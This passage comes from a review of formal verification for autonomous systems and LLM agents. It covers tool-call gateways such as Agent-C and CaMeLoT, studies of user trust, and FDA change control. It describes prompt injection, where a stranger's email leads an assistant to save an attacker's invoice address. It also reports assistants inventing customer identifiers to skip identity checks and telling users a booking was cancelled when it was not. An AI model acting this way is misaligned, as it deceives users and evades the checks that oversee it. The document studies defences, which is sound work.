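Designers can also use explicit rules for the important decisions and leave the details to other software. *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant* (Webster, Dixon and colleagues, 2014) verifies a rule-based planner for the Care-O-bot, a wheeled robot with an arm and a tray. The robot works in a suburban house in Hertfordshire, where more than 50 sensors detect things like an open fridge or someone sitting on the sofa.

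The planner has 31 rules, each with a condition and a list of actions. Under one rule, if the tray is raised and empty, the robot turns its light yellow, lowers the tray, turns the light white and records that the tray is down. The researchers translated the rules, mostly one for one, into a language for modelling teams of people and machines. Software then converted the result into input for SPIN, a model checker, which explores every possible run of a finite model.

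The model also needed a person. In the scenario, which lasts from noon to six, the person may sit down to watch television, go to the living room or the kitchen, send the robot to either room, or do nothing. The model checker has to consider every combination of these choices. Medicine is due at five. SPIN confirmed four properties:

- If the person tells the robot to go to the kitchen, it eventually gets there.
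- If the person tells it to go to the living-room sofa, it eventually gets there.
- If someone is on the sofa and the television is drawing more than 10 watts, the robot eventually comes over and asks whether the person would like to watch together.
- When it is five o'clock, the robot eventually believes that the medicine is due.

Each proof covered between 650,000 and 750,000 states and took 20 to 31 seconds on a laptop. The paper reports no faults in the planner.

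The properties are weaker than they sound. The last one was meant to ensure that the robot reminds the person to take the medicine, but a robot that believed the medicine was due and said nothing would still satisfy it. "Eventually" also sets no deadline. Because the rules themselves update the robot's beliefs, the model robot believes its tray is down once it has carried out the command to lower it. A real tray could be stuck, and no proof about the planner would reveal that.

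Still, the verifier needed far less work here than for the neural networks discussed earlier. The rules refer to the same things as the properties, such as the kitchen, the sofa and the time, whereas anyone verifying a neural network must first restate the property in terms of numerical inputs. Each rule reads and changes only a few variables, and most of them have only two values. If a property fails, the counterexample is a sequence of events that a designer can read, such as the person sitting down, the robot asking a question, and nothing happening at five o'clock. The designer can then change the rule that caused the failure, but no single weight in a neural network causes a wrong dose.

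A rule-based program can still grow too large to verify, because each new yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. The proofs already took 10 to 12 gigabytes of memory, and Webster and colleagues expected further rules to exhaust what was available. This limit matters because they wanted residents to add their own rules, such as a reminder at ten in the evening, and the system would have to check each new rule against the existing ones. Checking takes half a minute per property, which is practical as long as the model fits in memory.

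### Temporal rules on tool calls

An assistant built on a language model has no such list of rules inside it, but its tool calls pass through ordinary software that can enforce some rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules while the model is writing the call.

A rule might say that before the assistant opens a message, the message's owner must have logged in successfully. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C takes these steps:

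1. It reads the name of the tool and its arguments.
2. It looks up any facts the rules mention, such as who owns the message.
3. It adds the call to the record of earlier calls and asks a solver whether any continuation of that record would satisfy all the rules.
4. If one exists, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C discards it and the model tries again. After too many failures, an error message takes the place of the call.

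Agent-C can rewind an open-weight model to the point where the call began, but with a commercial model it has to send the whole prompt again, which costs more. If the solver runs out of time, Agent-C rejects the call, so a slow check makes the assistant less useful without making it less safe.

Kamath and colleagues prove that when Agent-C approves a call, a record that followed the rules before the call still follows them afterwards. "Follows the rules" here means that the assistant could still satisfy them, which is weaker than it sounds for rules about the future. If a rule says that every file the assistant opens must later be closed, Agent-C lets the assistant open a file because it can still close it. Like any gateway, Agent-C can block calls but can't make the model close the file. If the model stops first, the session ends with an error and the file stays open.

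The proof also assumes that the rules are right and that the lookups return correct facts. Like Weld and Etzioni's method, it requires that nothing else changes the data while the assistant works.

The tests used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and the assistant must follow a company's written policy. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The last two columns count only tasks that the assistant completed without breaking a rule.

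| Model and tasks | Followed the rules, alone | Followed the rules, Agent-C | Completed within the rules, alone | Completed within the rules, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 23.5% | 100% | 11.3% | 42.1% |
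| Qwen3-8B, airline | 34.7% | 100% | 12.0% | 39.3% |

The researchers also wrote 17 hostile tasks for each domain, in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as a refund to a different account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 29% of the hostile retail tasks on its own and none with Agent-C.

The theorem predicts the perfect scores, so they mainly confirm that the software works as designed. The gains in completed tasks are more surprising. Without Agent-C, GPT-5 broke a rule in nearly 29% of its airline runs, and none of those runs count as completed, though some may have given the customer what they wanted. The table therefore shows that more tasks succeeded within the rules, but not whether more tasks succeeded overall. Agent-C also made ordinary tasks about 44% slower with Qwen3-32B, a larger open model.

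Xiao and colleagues compile each of the tool-call rules described earlier into a finite automaton in advance, so checking a call takes one state transition instead of a run of the solver. The automaton for "no reading before login" needs only three states: logged out, logged in, and rule broken. They report that these checks are competitive with language-model judges and other guardrails on four benchmarks, and orders of magnitude faster.

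Their rules take the form of contracts, which separate what the assistant must do from what it may assume. A contract could let the assistant assume that the payment service supplies a valid spending limit and require the assistant to stay within it. If something goes wrong, the record shows whether the assistant or the service broke the contract, which would help a user work out whom to complain to.

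### Checking the whole plan first

Agent-C checks each call as the model makes it, so it may not detect until the last step that a task can't be completed within the rules. If the assistant writes its whole plan in advance, a verifier can check all of it before the assistant acts.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check to CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection from Google DeepMind. Prompt injection means hiding instructions for the assistant in a document or email it will read. In CaMeL, one language model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted mail but can't call tools. It can only fill in values the plan asks for, such as an email address, and each value carries a label recording where it came from.

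CaMeLoT turns this program into a finite-state machine with a state for each step. Where the program branches or loops, the machine can take either path. A model checker then tests rules such as "never send money to a recipient taken from untrusted text" on every path. If a rule fails, the planning model receives the counterexample and tries to repair the plan.

Because the whole plan is available, CaMeLoT can check duties as well as prohibitions. For example, it can reject a plan that opens a support ticket and on some path never resolves it or passes it on. But the guarantee covers only a model of the plan. The model leaves out the conditions on branches, so CaMeLoT may reject a safe plan because of a path the program could never take. It also treats tools as black boxes, so a plan can pass because it includes a step that closes the ticket, even if the tool fails when the plan runs. CaMeL's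 own checks handle facts that emerge only during the run, such as who can currently read a shared file.

The labels also have to be right. In the earlier example, a stranger's email persuaded the assistant to save a new address for invoices. A rule against untrusted recipients will catch the next invoice if the address keeps its label in the assistant's memory, but the plan will pass the check if the assistant saved the address as a plain note and lost the label.

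Nikolaou and colleagues report three kinds of result:

- CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies. On 97 ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, both systems let 42 plans through successfully and blocked 17, and 22 failed for other reasons. They disagreed on the remaining 16.
- In a scenario about responding to a hacked computer, CaMeLoT caught all seven plans that the researchers had made unsafe, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. They had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so a large difference was expected.
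- A language model extracted the required actions from the user's request exactly right in 85 of the 97 tasks. It picked from ten types of requirement, and ordinary code wrote the formulas, which prevented malformed formulas but not misunderstandings.

The 97 tasks contained no attacks, so the 17 plans that both systems blocked were legitimate requests, and blocking them hindered users. The comparison also doesn't measure how well CaMeLoT resists prompt injection, because there were no attacks to resist.

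### The text the assistant writes

All of these guarantees are about tool calls, but much of what an assistant does for its user is write text. When the model stops calling tools and writes an answer, Agent-C checks only whether its rules allow the sequence of calls to end there. The assistant can therefore tell its user, without breaking any rule, that it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't.

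Text inside a tool call is only slightly easier to control. A rule can check that an email goes to the user's accountant and that the user was logged in. It can also search the message for particular words, and Xiao and colleagues include such tests for the model's replies too. But a rule against the word "clinic" would stop "my bill from the clinic" and let through "what I paid for the chemotherapy". Labels on data work better because they can restrict who receives anything derived from the health folder, whatever the wording. They still can't determine whether the email is true, fair or what the user meant to say.

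This limitation can also weaken rules about actions. Many policies require the user's explicit approval before the assistant does something irreversible. To encode this requirement, Kamath and colleagues gave the assistant a tool that only records that the user has agreed. If the model misreads a hesitant reply and calls this tool, the record shows an approval and the rule is satisfied. The user may also have agreed to a misleading summary. An approval button outside the model's control would at least prove that the user pressed it, though not that they understood what they were approving.

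### When blocking leaves the task undone

A gateway that refuses every action is perfectly safe, so the loss of usefulness to the user matters as much as the guarantee. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found that this loss was very large. Their safety checks intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the assistants completed fewer than 5% of tasks both successfully and safely.

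They used the same 165 τ-bench tasks as Agent-C, with two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Each model ran in three arrangements:

- The model calls tools directly, with no check.
- The model takes turns as planner, actor and checker, and the checker applies only general standards of correctness.
- The arrangement is the same, but the checker's prompt also contains the company's rules.

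Three repetitions brought the total to 2,970 runs. A run counted as unsafe if the assistant changed something before verifying the customer's identity, carried out an irreversible transaction without explicit confirmation, or used made-up data such as an invented customer number. A script searched the records for these violations, and a language model cross-checked its labels.

The assistants rarely recovered after a refusal. At best, 21% of the runs with at least one intervention succeeded, and in the more complex retail tasks almost none did. The checks also made the models process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. Most violations by the better-performing assistants involved invented customer identifiers, which let them skip the identity check.

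The headline figure of 94% is the highest value, while the 5% describes most settings, so the two may not come from the same setting. The paper's abstract also applies the 94% to actions, but its introduction applies it to whole runs, which is quite a different claim. If a run contained ten forbidden attempts and the checker independently caught each with 94% probability, at least one would get through in 46% of such runs.

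The checker was also not a verifier in the sense used here. It was the same small language model with a different prompt, and if the actor failed three times in a row, the system carried out the actor's last proposal anyway.

Dantas and colleagues call this trade-off the most consequential empirical finding in their review, but give the evidence their lowest certainty rating, "Very Low", which means that further studies will probably produce substantially different figures. They consider the study itself at moderate risk of bias, but the main problem is that nobody has replicated it.

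Model size can't fully explain why Agent-C's results differ so much from the other study's. Agent-C's weakest model, Qwen3-8B, is smaller than either model in that study, yet it completed 42% of the retail tasks within the rules.

The kind of checker probably matters a great deal. Kamath and colleagues also tested DynaGuard, which uses a language model as the judge. On the retail tasks, Qwen3-32B completed 25.5% within the rules on its own, 9.6% with DynaGuard and 53.3% with Agent-C. The drop with DynaGuard looks like the same loss in task completion, and it did not occur with Agent-C's solver. On the airline tasks, however, DynaGuard barely changed this model's results and improved those of the two smaller models.

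The two systems also differ in what they do after a call is refused. Agent-C keeps looking for a call that the rules allow and never carries out a forbidden one, while the other system could run out of attempts and let the violation through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the simulated customers in Agent-C's tests. A model with 7 billion parameters played them in the other study, where a confused customer could derail a conversation that the assistant was handling well.

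The two studies may count different things as safe, which is the most awkward possibility for Agent-C. Its retail rule requires a successful lookup of the customer's email address before the assistant opens an order. A lookup with a valid address satisfies the rule even if the model got the address from somewhere other than the customer. Sah and colleagues would count an invented address as a violation even if it was correct. They would also look for the customer's confirmation in the conversation, whereas Agent-C checks for a call to the approval tool.

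Running their script on Agent-C's records would show how many of its perfect runs contain invented identifiers or approvals that no customer gave. If many do, ordinary code could fix part of the problem. The gateway could require every identifier in a tool call to appear in the customer's messages or in the result of an earlier call, which is close to what CaMeL's labels already record.

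## The argument from verifiability to users' trust

Kamath and colleagues can prove that their gateway stops every tool call that breaks its rules, but someone deciding whether to give an assistant access to her mailbox will probably never see that proof. Supporters of verification often argue that such proofs give users good reason to trust a system. "Trust" can mean several things, so the argument needs definitions.

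### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treat all trust in AI as trust in a *contract*, an explicit or unspoken commitment about how the system will behave. A pump wearer may trust her pump to respect its dose limit but not to wake her in time. Four terms need separating:

- *Trust* is an attitude. The user believes that the system can keep the contract, and she accepts the risk that it won't.
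- *Reliance* is behaviour, such as going to sleep without checking glucose. Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, describe trust as a subjective evaluation that may lead to a decision to rely.
- *Trustworthiness* belongs to the system, which has it if it can keep the contract.
- *Warranted trust* is trust that exists because the system is trustworthy.

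The test for warranted trust is causal. A user's trust is warranted if making the system worse at keeping its contract would change that trust.

People can trust a system that doesn't deserve it. A wearer might trust her pump because its app looks polished. She would still trust it if the maker swapped in a dangerous dosing policy, so her trust is unwarranted even if the present policy happens to be good. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study in which a tool's interface could raise doctors' confidence without making them significantly more accurate.

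A good system can also fail to win trust. Suppose someone wears the toy pump with its 2-unit cap. Half an hour after starting at 200 mg/dL, her glucose is still 200, and the pump gives no more insulin because the 1.8 units it has delivered have not acted yet. She decides the pump is broken and gives herself 2 units by hand. Together with the pump's insulin, this lowers her glucose to 48.

For this reason, Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, counts a system as trustworthy only if the people it works with will dependably use it correctly. By that standard, the toy pump needs at least a screen that shows active insulin.

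### The argument and its supporters

The argument from verifiability to trust has five premises:

1. Testing and inspection leave too many cases unseen.
2. A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow.
3. The proved property is one that the user cares about.
4. The assumptions hold for this user, and continue to hold after each update.
5. The user learns of the proof and understands what it covers.

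If all five are true, the user has good reason to trust the system with the contract that the property describes.

Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability*, make a version of this argument on behalf of the Verifiability Node, a research group within a £33 million UK programme. They write that if we can prove that a robot always works reliably and for our benefit, "then we are more likely to trust it". They want to create a "verified autonomy store", where systems would be rigorously verified when developers submit them and again as they evolve.

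*Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* (Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2024) builds verification into the definition of trust. One agent trusts another with a task if the other intends to do it and the first can verify that the other has the ability and knowledge to do it. This definition could work for software agents that run checks on each other. Applied to people, it would mean that hardly any pump wearers trust their pumps, because few can verify what the pumps are able to do.

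*Verifiably Safe and Trusted Human-AI Systems* (2023) is more cautious. It argues that wide adoption depends on social trustworthiness as well as technical safety, and that formal methods should start from how users understand trust.

"More likely to trust it" is a prediction about people that only experiments can test. The five premises support a different claim, that people *should* trust the system, and either claim could be true without the other.

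### What a good record leaves out

Tests can miss dangerous failures, such as the rare ones König and colleagues found in a pole-balancing policy. But people have good reason to trust many things without a formal proof, such as aspirin and elevators. Jacovi and colleagues accept performance in real use as a source of warranted trust if future conditions resemble past ones. If a pump fault would show up every few weeks, a year without any sign of it is good evidence that the pump doesn't have it.

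A track record is weaker evidence when the system keeps learning. A year of records from a pump that keeps updating covers many different policies, and may not include the one it runs tonight. Akintunde and colleagues make a similar point about a delivery vehicle whose excellent record is a poor guide to whether it can make the next delivery, because its battery is nearly empty. So the first premise is too strong as a general claim, but it is reasonable for rare failures and for systems that keep changing.

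### Proofs that nobody reads

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs about programs do not deserve the confidence people place in mathematical proofs. Mathematicians read each other's proofs, explain them to colleagues, look for simpler versions and use the theorems in other work, which tends to expose mistakes. Proofs about programs are long and full of trivial detail, so hardly anyone reads them, and an error can go unnoticed. De Millo and colleagues also saw no reason to expect a modified program to be easier to verify than the original.

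Supporters of verification reply that a computer can check the proofs. A proof assistant such as Rocq checks every step with a fairly small program, which many people use for many different proofs. That program therefore gets the kind of scrutiny that De Millo and colleagues wanted for proofs.

This reply is good for proof assistants but weaker for neural network verifiers, which are newer and more complicated, and which Szász and colleagues showed can be fooled. The annual verification competition helps because developers can compare their tools' answers. Some verifiers can also write out a proof for a separate, simpler program to check.

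No checker can determine whether the specification is the right one, so people still have to read it. If 100,000 wearers each get a newly verified policy every week, the maker produces 5.2 million proofs a year. Nobody will read those, but doctors and engineers could read the one specification that all the proofs share. Publishing it would answer much of the 1979 objection.

### The program and the machine

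The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can never guarantee what a machine will do, because a running program is a physical process. A proof can establish what follows from a set of axioms, but only observation can support the claim that a particular machine behaves as those axioms describe.

The article caused an uproar. Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson and David Gries, protested in a joint letter that Fetzer had misrepresented the field and attacked a claim that its researchers don't make. The logician Jon Barwise pointed out that the same gap exists wherever people apply mathematics to the world. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge, for example, is also reasoning about a model of the bridge.

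Both replies are fair, but they concede Fetzer's main point. The second premise holds because it includes the words "that its assumptions allow", and one of those assumptions is that the hardware works. But a wearer has to trust the whole device. If the tube between the pump and her body kinks, she may get no insulin even if every command was correct.

### VIPER

A British dispute in the late 1980s shows how easily people can lose track of what a proof covers. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a defence laboratory, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses where a fault could kill people. Its promoters said the chip had a formal specification and a proof that it met that specification.

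The design had several levels of description, from an abstract specification down to a circuit. A full proof would have needed to connect each level to the next. Avra Cohn of Cambridge University used a proof assistant to connect the top two levels, then completed part of the proof for the level below. The laboratory relied on simulation and other checks for the circuit. Cohn warned in print that the word "verified" could give a false sense of security, and that no proof could establish that a description matched the physical chip.

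Charter Technologies, which had a licence to market VIPER, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, alleging that the claims about the proof had misled it. The company went into liquidation before a court could hear the case. Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, specialists who reviewed the work for NASA, found that engineers had simulated and informally checked the chip extensively but had not formally verified it.

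The laboratory's defenders thought its checks were rigorous enough to be called a "proof". The lawsuit was not about an accident, and Cohn's proofs may well have been entirely correct. But if Charter's complaint was justified, even a technology company selling the chip had misunderstood what the proofs covered. A patient who reads "proved safe" on a box is much less able to find out what was proved.

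### The user's concerns and the user's life

Earlier sections showed how limited the provable properties are. Mousavi and colleagues would like to prove that a system acts for our benefit, but this runs into the same difficulty as the formula for "acts in my interest". Jacovi and colleagues offer a more modest approach, in which broad trust comes from many separate contracts. A user could have good reason to trust an assistant never to delete her files without having good reason to trust its summaries of her mail.

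Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, found a similar mismatch with a label that covers security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. The 302 people they surveyed in Switzerland rated all four criteria as important, but only 55.3% agreed that the label addressed their concerns. In a separate set of interviews with 12 people, some wanted to know how often the AI gave the right answer, which the label didn't cover.

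Whether a proof's assumptions hold for a particular person, and still hold after an update, depends partly on what the maker does. But the user may be the first to know that an assumption has failed. She knows that she went for a run this evening or started a new medicine, while the pump has only her glucose readings. The fourth premise therefore depends partly on the fifth, because a user who doesn't know that the proof assumes no exercise won't know to tell the pump about her run or take extra care that night.

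A user doesn't have to understand the proof. Jacovi and colleagues allow for trust by proxy, in which an expert examines the system and other people trust the expert. Similarly, a patient can reasonably trust a doctor who cites respectable studies, even if the patient can't follow them.

But trust by proxy is warranted only if the maker would not claim a proof without having a valid one. If the maker would print "proved safe" on the box anyway, or leave the words in the app after an update fails verification, the user would trust the pump just as much when it got worse. An automatic check could remove the claim from the app whenever the current policy has no valid proof.

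### Experiments with labels

Scharowski and colleagues tested whether their label affects trust. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations. They rated both from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and then rated them again, assuming the AI had the label.

| Rating | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
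| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

They report effect sizes between 0.27 and 0.51, which they call small to medium. These figures match the average change divided by the spread of the changes, which is smaller than the spread of the ratings. Dividing by the spread of the first ratings gives effect sizes of 0.18 to 0.30, which can be compared more fairly with those from experiments on separate groups. The study also had no group that gave two ratings without seeing the label, and participants could easily guess which answer the researchers expected, which may account for some of the increase.

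*Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) reports three studies in which a simple certification label increased trust in AI, but *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies of labels, one of them about AI, that found no effect on trust. One proposed explanation is that labels help only when people start with little confidence in a system. The Swiss survey found larger increases in high-stakes uses, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

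Stated trust can also change without much change in reliance. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real dilemma from their own lives with a chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with them. Warnings about this tendency or its effects lowered trust in the chatbot's morals and performance by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had a limited effect on how far participants went along with its advice. If reassuring labels work the same way, a rise in survey ratings may be a poor guide to what people will do with a pump.

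### An experiment with a claimed proof

A certification label usually means that an organisation has examined a product or the way a company works, which is much less specific than a proof. Tausch and colleagues compared the two in an online experiment with 520 people in Germany.

Participants imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser from an online bank invest any part of it. One group read about a software adviser but got no information on its quality. Another group read that TÜV, a German inspection body known for testing cars, had certified the adviser. A third read that the bank had mathematically verified the adviser and formally proved that it functioned correctly. The last group read about a human adviser with professional certification.

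| Adviser | People | Trust (1–5) | Felt understanding (1–5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, no information | 129 | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Software, certified | 130 | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Software, "proved" | 133 | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human | 128 | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The differences in trust between the three software advisers were tiny and not statistically significant (η² = 0.003, meaning the type of adviser explained 0.3% of the variation), although the researchers had predicted that trust would be highest for the proved one. The result for investments was similar (η² = 0.003).

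The null result for trust is more informative than the one for investments. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the reported figures puts the effect of the claimed proof on trust, compared with no information, between about −0.34 and +0.10 points. This rules out all but a very small increase. For investments, the interval runs from about −€3,300 to +€12,000, so a substantial increase remains possible. The higher median in the "proved" group hints at one, but a test based on ranks instead of averages also found no significant difference.

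The one effect of the claim of a proof was that people who read it felt they understood the adviser better than people who read nothing about quality, by about half a standard deviation. They had learned that a computer had checked the adviser's results, but very little about how it chose investments.

The experiment was limited because the money was imaginary and nobody used a working system. Participants also read that the proof didn't guarantee proper standards and processes in the adviser's work, which may have reduced the reassurance. On the other hand, trust didn't rise even though the text promised "correct functioning", a much broader claim than a verifier could support. A realistic proof might show only that the adviser always recommends low-risk investments to clients who want to avoid risk.

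None of these experiments isolates the effect of an actual proof, though Tausch and colleagues isolated the effect of telling people that one exists, which is the part most users encounter. A test of the whole argument would give two groups the same verified system, tell only one group about the proof, and measure what people do over several weeks.

So far, there is little evidence that proofs make people more likely to trust a system. This doesn't refute the claim that people should trust a verified system. If participants ignored a proof that applied to them, they may have been too cautious, although it is sensible to ignore an unsupported claim from a bank.

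### Trust that changes with experience

At the end of the experiment, participants learned that the adviser had either gained 10% a year for five years or lost 3% a year. These returns affected their trust far more than the claim of a proof. But a loss in a falling market is no evidence against a proof that the adviser acts in line with its clients' attitude to risk. Users can lose trust in a system that has met its contract, or gain trust for reasons unrelated to the proof.

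Salehi Fathabadi (2026), in *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, argues that most approaches to verifying trust treat it as a fixed condition, whereas real trust grows with success, falls after failures and sometimes recovers. She also warns of "certification theatre", in which a system meets formal requirements that don't address people's concerns about understanding, control and accountability. She proposes involving users and other affected people in writing the specification, challenging the assumptions and interpreting the results.

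The first criticism applies mainly to a specialised literature that describes trust relations in logic. Most proofs in earlier sections are about doses, files or tool calls, and a proof about a dose limit remains valid whether or not the wearer trusts her pump. But Salehi Fathabadi is right that such a proof doesn't keep the wearer's trust in line with what was proved, and the investment experiment is consistent with that.

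Her proposed solution is harder to accept. She sketches a new temporal logic for requirements such as

G (E → F A)

E means that a user takes in new evidence about the system, and A means that the user's trust changes as it should. As with the pump's alarm, F sets no deadline, so the formula would hold even if trust adjusted years later. A verifier would also need a mathematical model of how people change their minds. Her worked example instead models the trust that self-driving vehicles place in traffic signals, which they rate for reliability. People don't follow an exact rule when they adjust their trust, as the software in these vehicles can.

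Another of her formulas requires every routing decision to come with a comprehensible explanation. The logic is simple, but somebody would have to test the explanations on people to find out whether they are comprehensible. The paper describes itself as a vision and reports no large empirical test of its framework. Its warning about certification for show is plausible, especially after VIPER, but the paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

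The advice to involve users is still good, and it doesn't depend on the new logic. Pump wearers reading a list of assumptions would probably soon notice that it excludes exercise.

### When users stop checking

A proof can make a user less safe if she thinks it covers more than it does. Suppose an insulin pump would cause dangerous lows on 1.5% of nights if the wearer did nothing. She checks her glucose before bed and during the night and catches 90% of these lows in time, which leaves 0.15% of nights. A proof then leads the maker to remove a fault that causes a third of the lows, but it doesn't cover the rest, which follow evening exercise. If she stops checking because she thinks the proof covers those too, she will have dangerous lows on 1% of nights.

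Before the proof, she comes to harm on 0.15% of nights, or about once every two years. If she keeps checking after the proof, the rate falls to 0.1%. If she stops because the system has been "proved safe", it rises to 1%, or three or four nights a year.

More generally, let a be the rate of failures that the proof rules out, b the rate of those it doesn't cover, and m the share of failures that the user's own checks miss. If her checks catch both kinds equally well, she comes to harm at a rate of (a + b)m without the proof. With it, the rate is bm′, where m′ is the share she misses afterwards. The proof makes her safer only if

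m′/m < 1 + a/b

In the example, the right-hand side is 1.5, so the benefit disappears once she misses 15% of problems instead of 10%. If the proof had ruled out nine-tenths of the failures, she could have stopped checking altogether and been no worse off. A narrow proof must therefore be communicated much more carefully than a broad one.

De Millo and colleagues had a similar worry about designers. They thought people who believe they have proved a structure correct tend to remove the redundancy they built in when they were less sure, so any failure that does come is massive and uncontrolled. They called this the Titanic effect.

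Evidence from users suggests that the danger is real, though most of that evidence doesn't involve proofs. Akintunde and colleagues cite research in which people trusted robots too much in high-risk situations, even after seeing them malfunction. Huang and Kwiatkowska attribute a fatal Tesla crash to the driver relying too much on the car's autopilot. Some of Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees feared that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

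Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study that is more relevant to proofs. Houston and Taylor found that a seal covering an online shop's business and security practices made customers expect better products too. A user who reads that her assistant is "proved safe" might similarly stop reading the emails it writes, even though the proof covers only who receives them.

In the investment experiment, telling people there was a proof didn't change their trust in the adviser, but it made them feel that they understood it better. This is another reason for concern, because someone who overestimates her understanding of a pump may see no reason to ask what its proof leaves out. But none of the experiments described here establishes whether people who hear about a proof check less.

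Listing every assumption on a product's label is unlikely to help. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of AI labels, some interviewees worried that technical measures would overwhelm or bore users. Even short labels cause misunderstandings. Only 2 of the 12 people interviewed in Switzerland thought that the definition of "fair user interaction" matched what they had expected.

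Reminders at the right moment would probably work better. The pump could ask before bedtime whether the wearer has exercised that evening. If she says yes, it could tell her that its guarantee against low glucose doesn't apply tonight and offer to set an alarm for two in the morning.

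## What a proof is worth to a regulator

Regulators usually approve one version of a product on evidence about that version, but an adaptive pump may run a different policy a week later. If every change needed a new approval, the pump could hardly adapt, but without any new approvals, the original would soon describe a version no longer in use.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's decision that a system complies with the regulations, and calls this a legal rather than a scientific assessment. A proof can therefore only be evidence in that decision, and its value depends on what it adds to the test results a regulator already receives.

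### What a proof adds to test results

Suppose the maker of the toy pump wants to let it choose any dosing threshold T from 160 to 200 mg/dL and any cap c from 1.0 to 1.6 units. In steps of 1 mg/dL and 0.05 units, that makes 533 combinations. Testing each one on 300 nights without a failure would take nearly 160,000 nights, and would still only bound each failure rate at 1%. The earlier safety condition, T − 55c ≥ 70, covers all of them, because T − 55c is 72 at the worst combination. The maker could test only the riskiest combination, but showing that it is the riskiest would itself take a small proof.

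A proof also requires less trust in the maker. A regulator who reads a test report has to believe that the maker ran the tests properly and left none out, but she can recheck a proof on her own computer. She also has to confirm that the proof is about the policy in the device, by comparing the digital fingerprint of the verified file with that of the installed one. If the maker wants to keep the weights secret, a scheme like Shang and colleagues' lets an auditor check how a model changed, but not how it behaves, even if the person who fine-tuned it is dishonest.

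The regulator still has to trust the assumed sensitivity of 55, which comes from measurements on people.

### Change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with changing products through *predetermined change control plans*. The maker describes future changes in its original application, and FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The current text for AI-enabled devices is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends three parts, which the edition it replaced, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), names and defines:

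- The *Description of Modifications* lists the specific changes the maker plans.
- The *Modification Protocol* explains how the maker will develop, validate and implement them. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
- The *Impact Assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and describes how the maker will reduce the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without a new application for each one. Other changes fall under the ordinary rules. The guidance also covers when a modification still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

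FDA doesn't ask for a formal proof, and the performance evaluation it has in mind consists of tests. But the guidance isn't binding, and a maker may take another approach that satisfies the law. A proof would fit most naturally into the Modification Protocol, as one of the checks an update must pass. The toy pump's plan might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Description of Modifications | The pump may set T from 160 to 200 and c from 1.0 to 1.6, separately for each wearer |
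| Modification Protocol | The pump re-estimates both settings weekly from the wearer's records, rejects values outside the ranges and carries over its count of active insulin |
| Impact Assessment | A lower T or a higher c corrects high glucose sooner but leaves less margin against lows. The proof puts the floor at 72 for sensitivities up to 55, without exercise |

The proof explains only two of the four limits. The inequality also allows T = 1,000, at which the pump never gives insulin. The upper limit on T and the lower limit on c have to come from clinical evidence about how much high glucose is acceptable.

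The maker would need a new submission to use safe settings outside these ranges, such as T = 150 with c = 1.45. It could avoid this by making the inequality itself one of the limits in the plan.

It's debatable whether a weekly change to T is a modification. If the FDA reviewed the rule for adjusting T as part of the pump, a new value of T could count as normal operation, like a new dose. A plan would then matter mainly when the maker changes the rule or retrains a neural network. Either way, the regulator needs evidence that every setting the rule can produce is acceptable.

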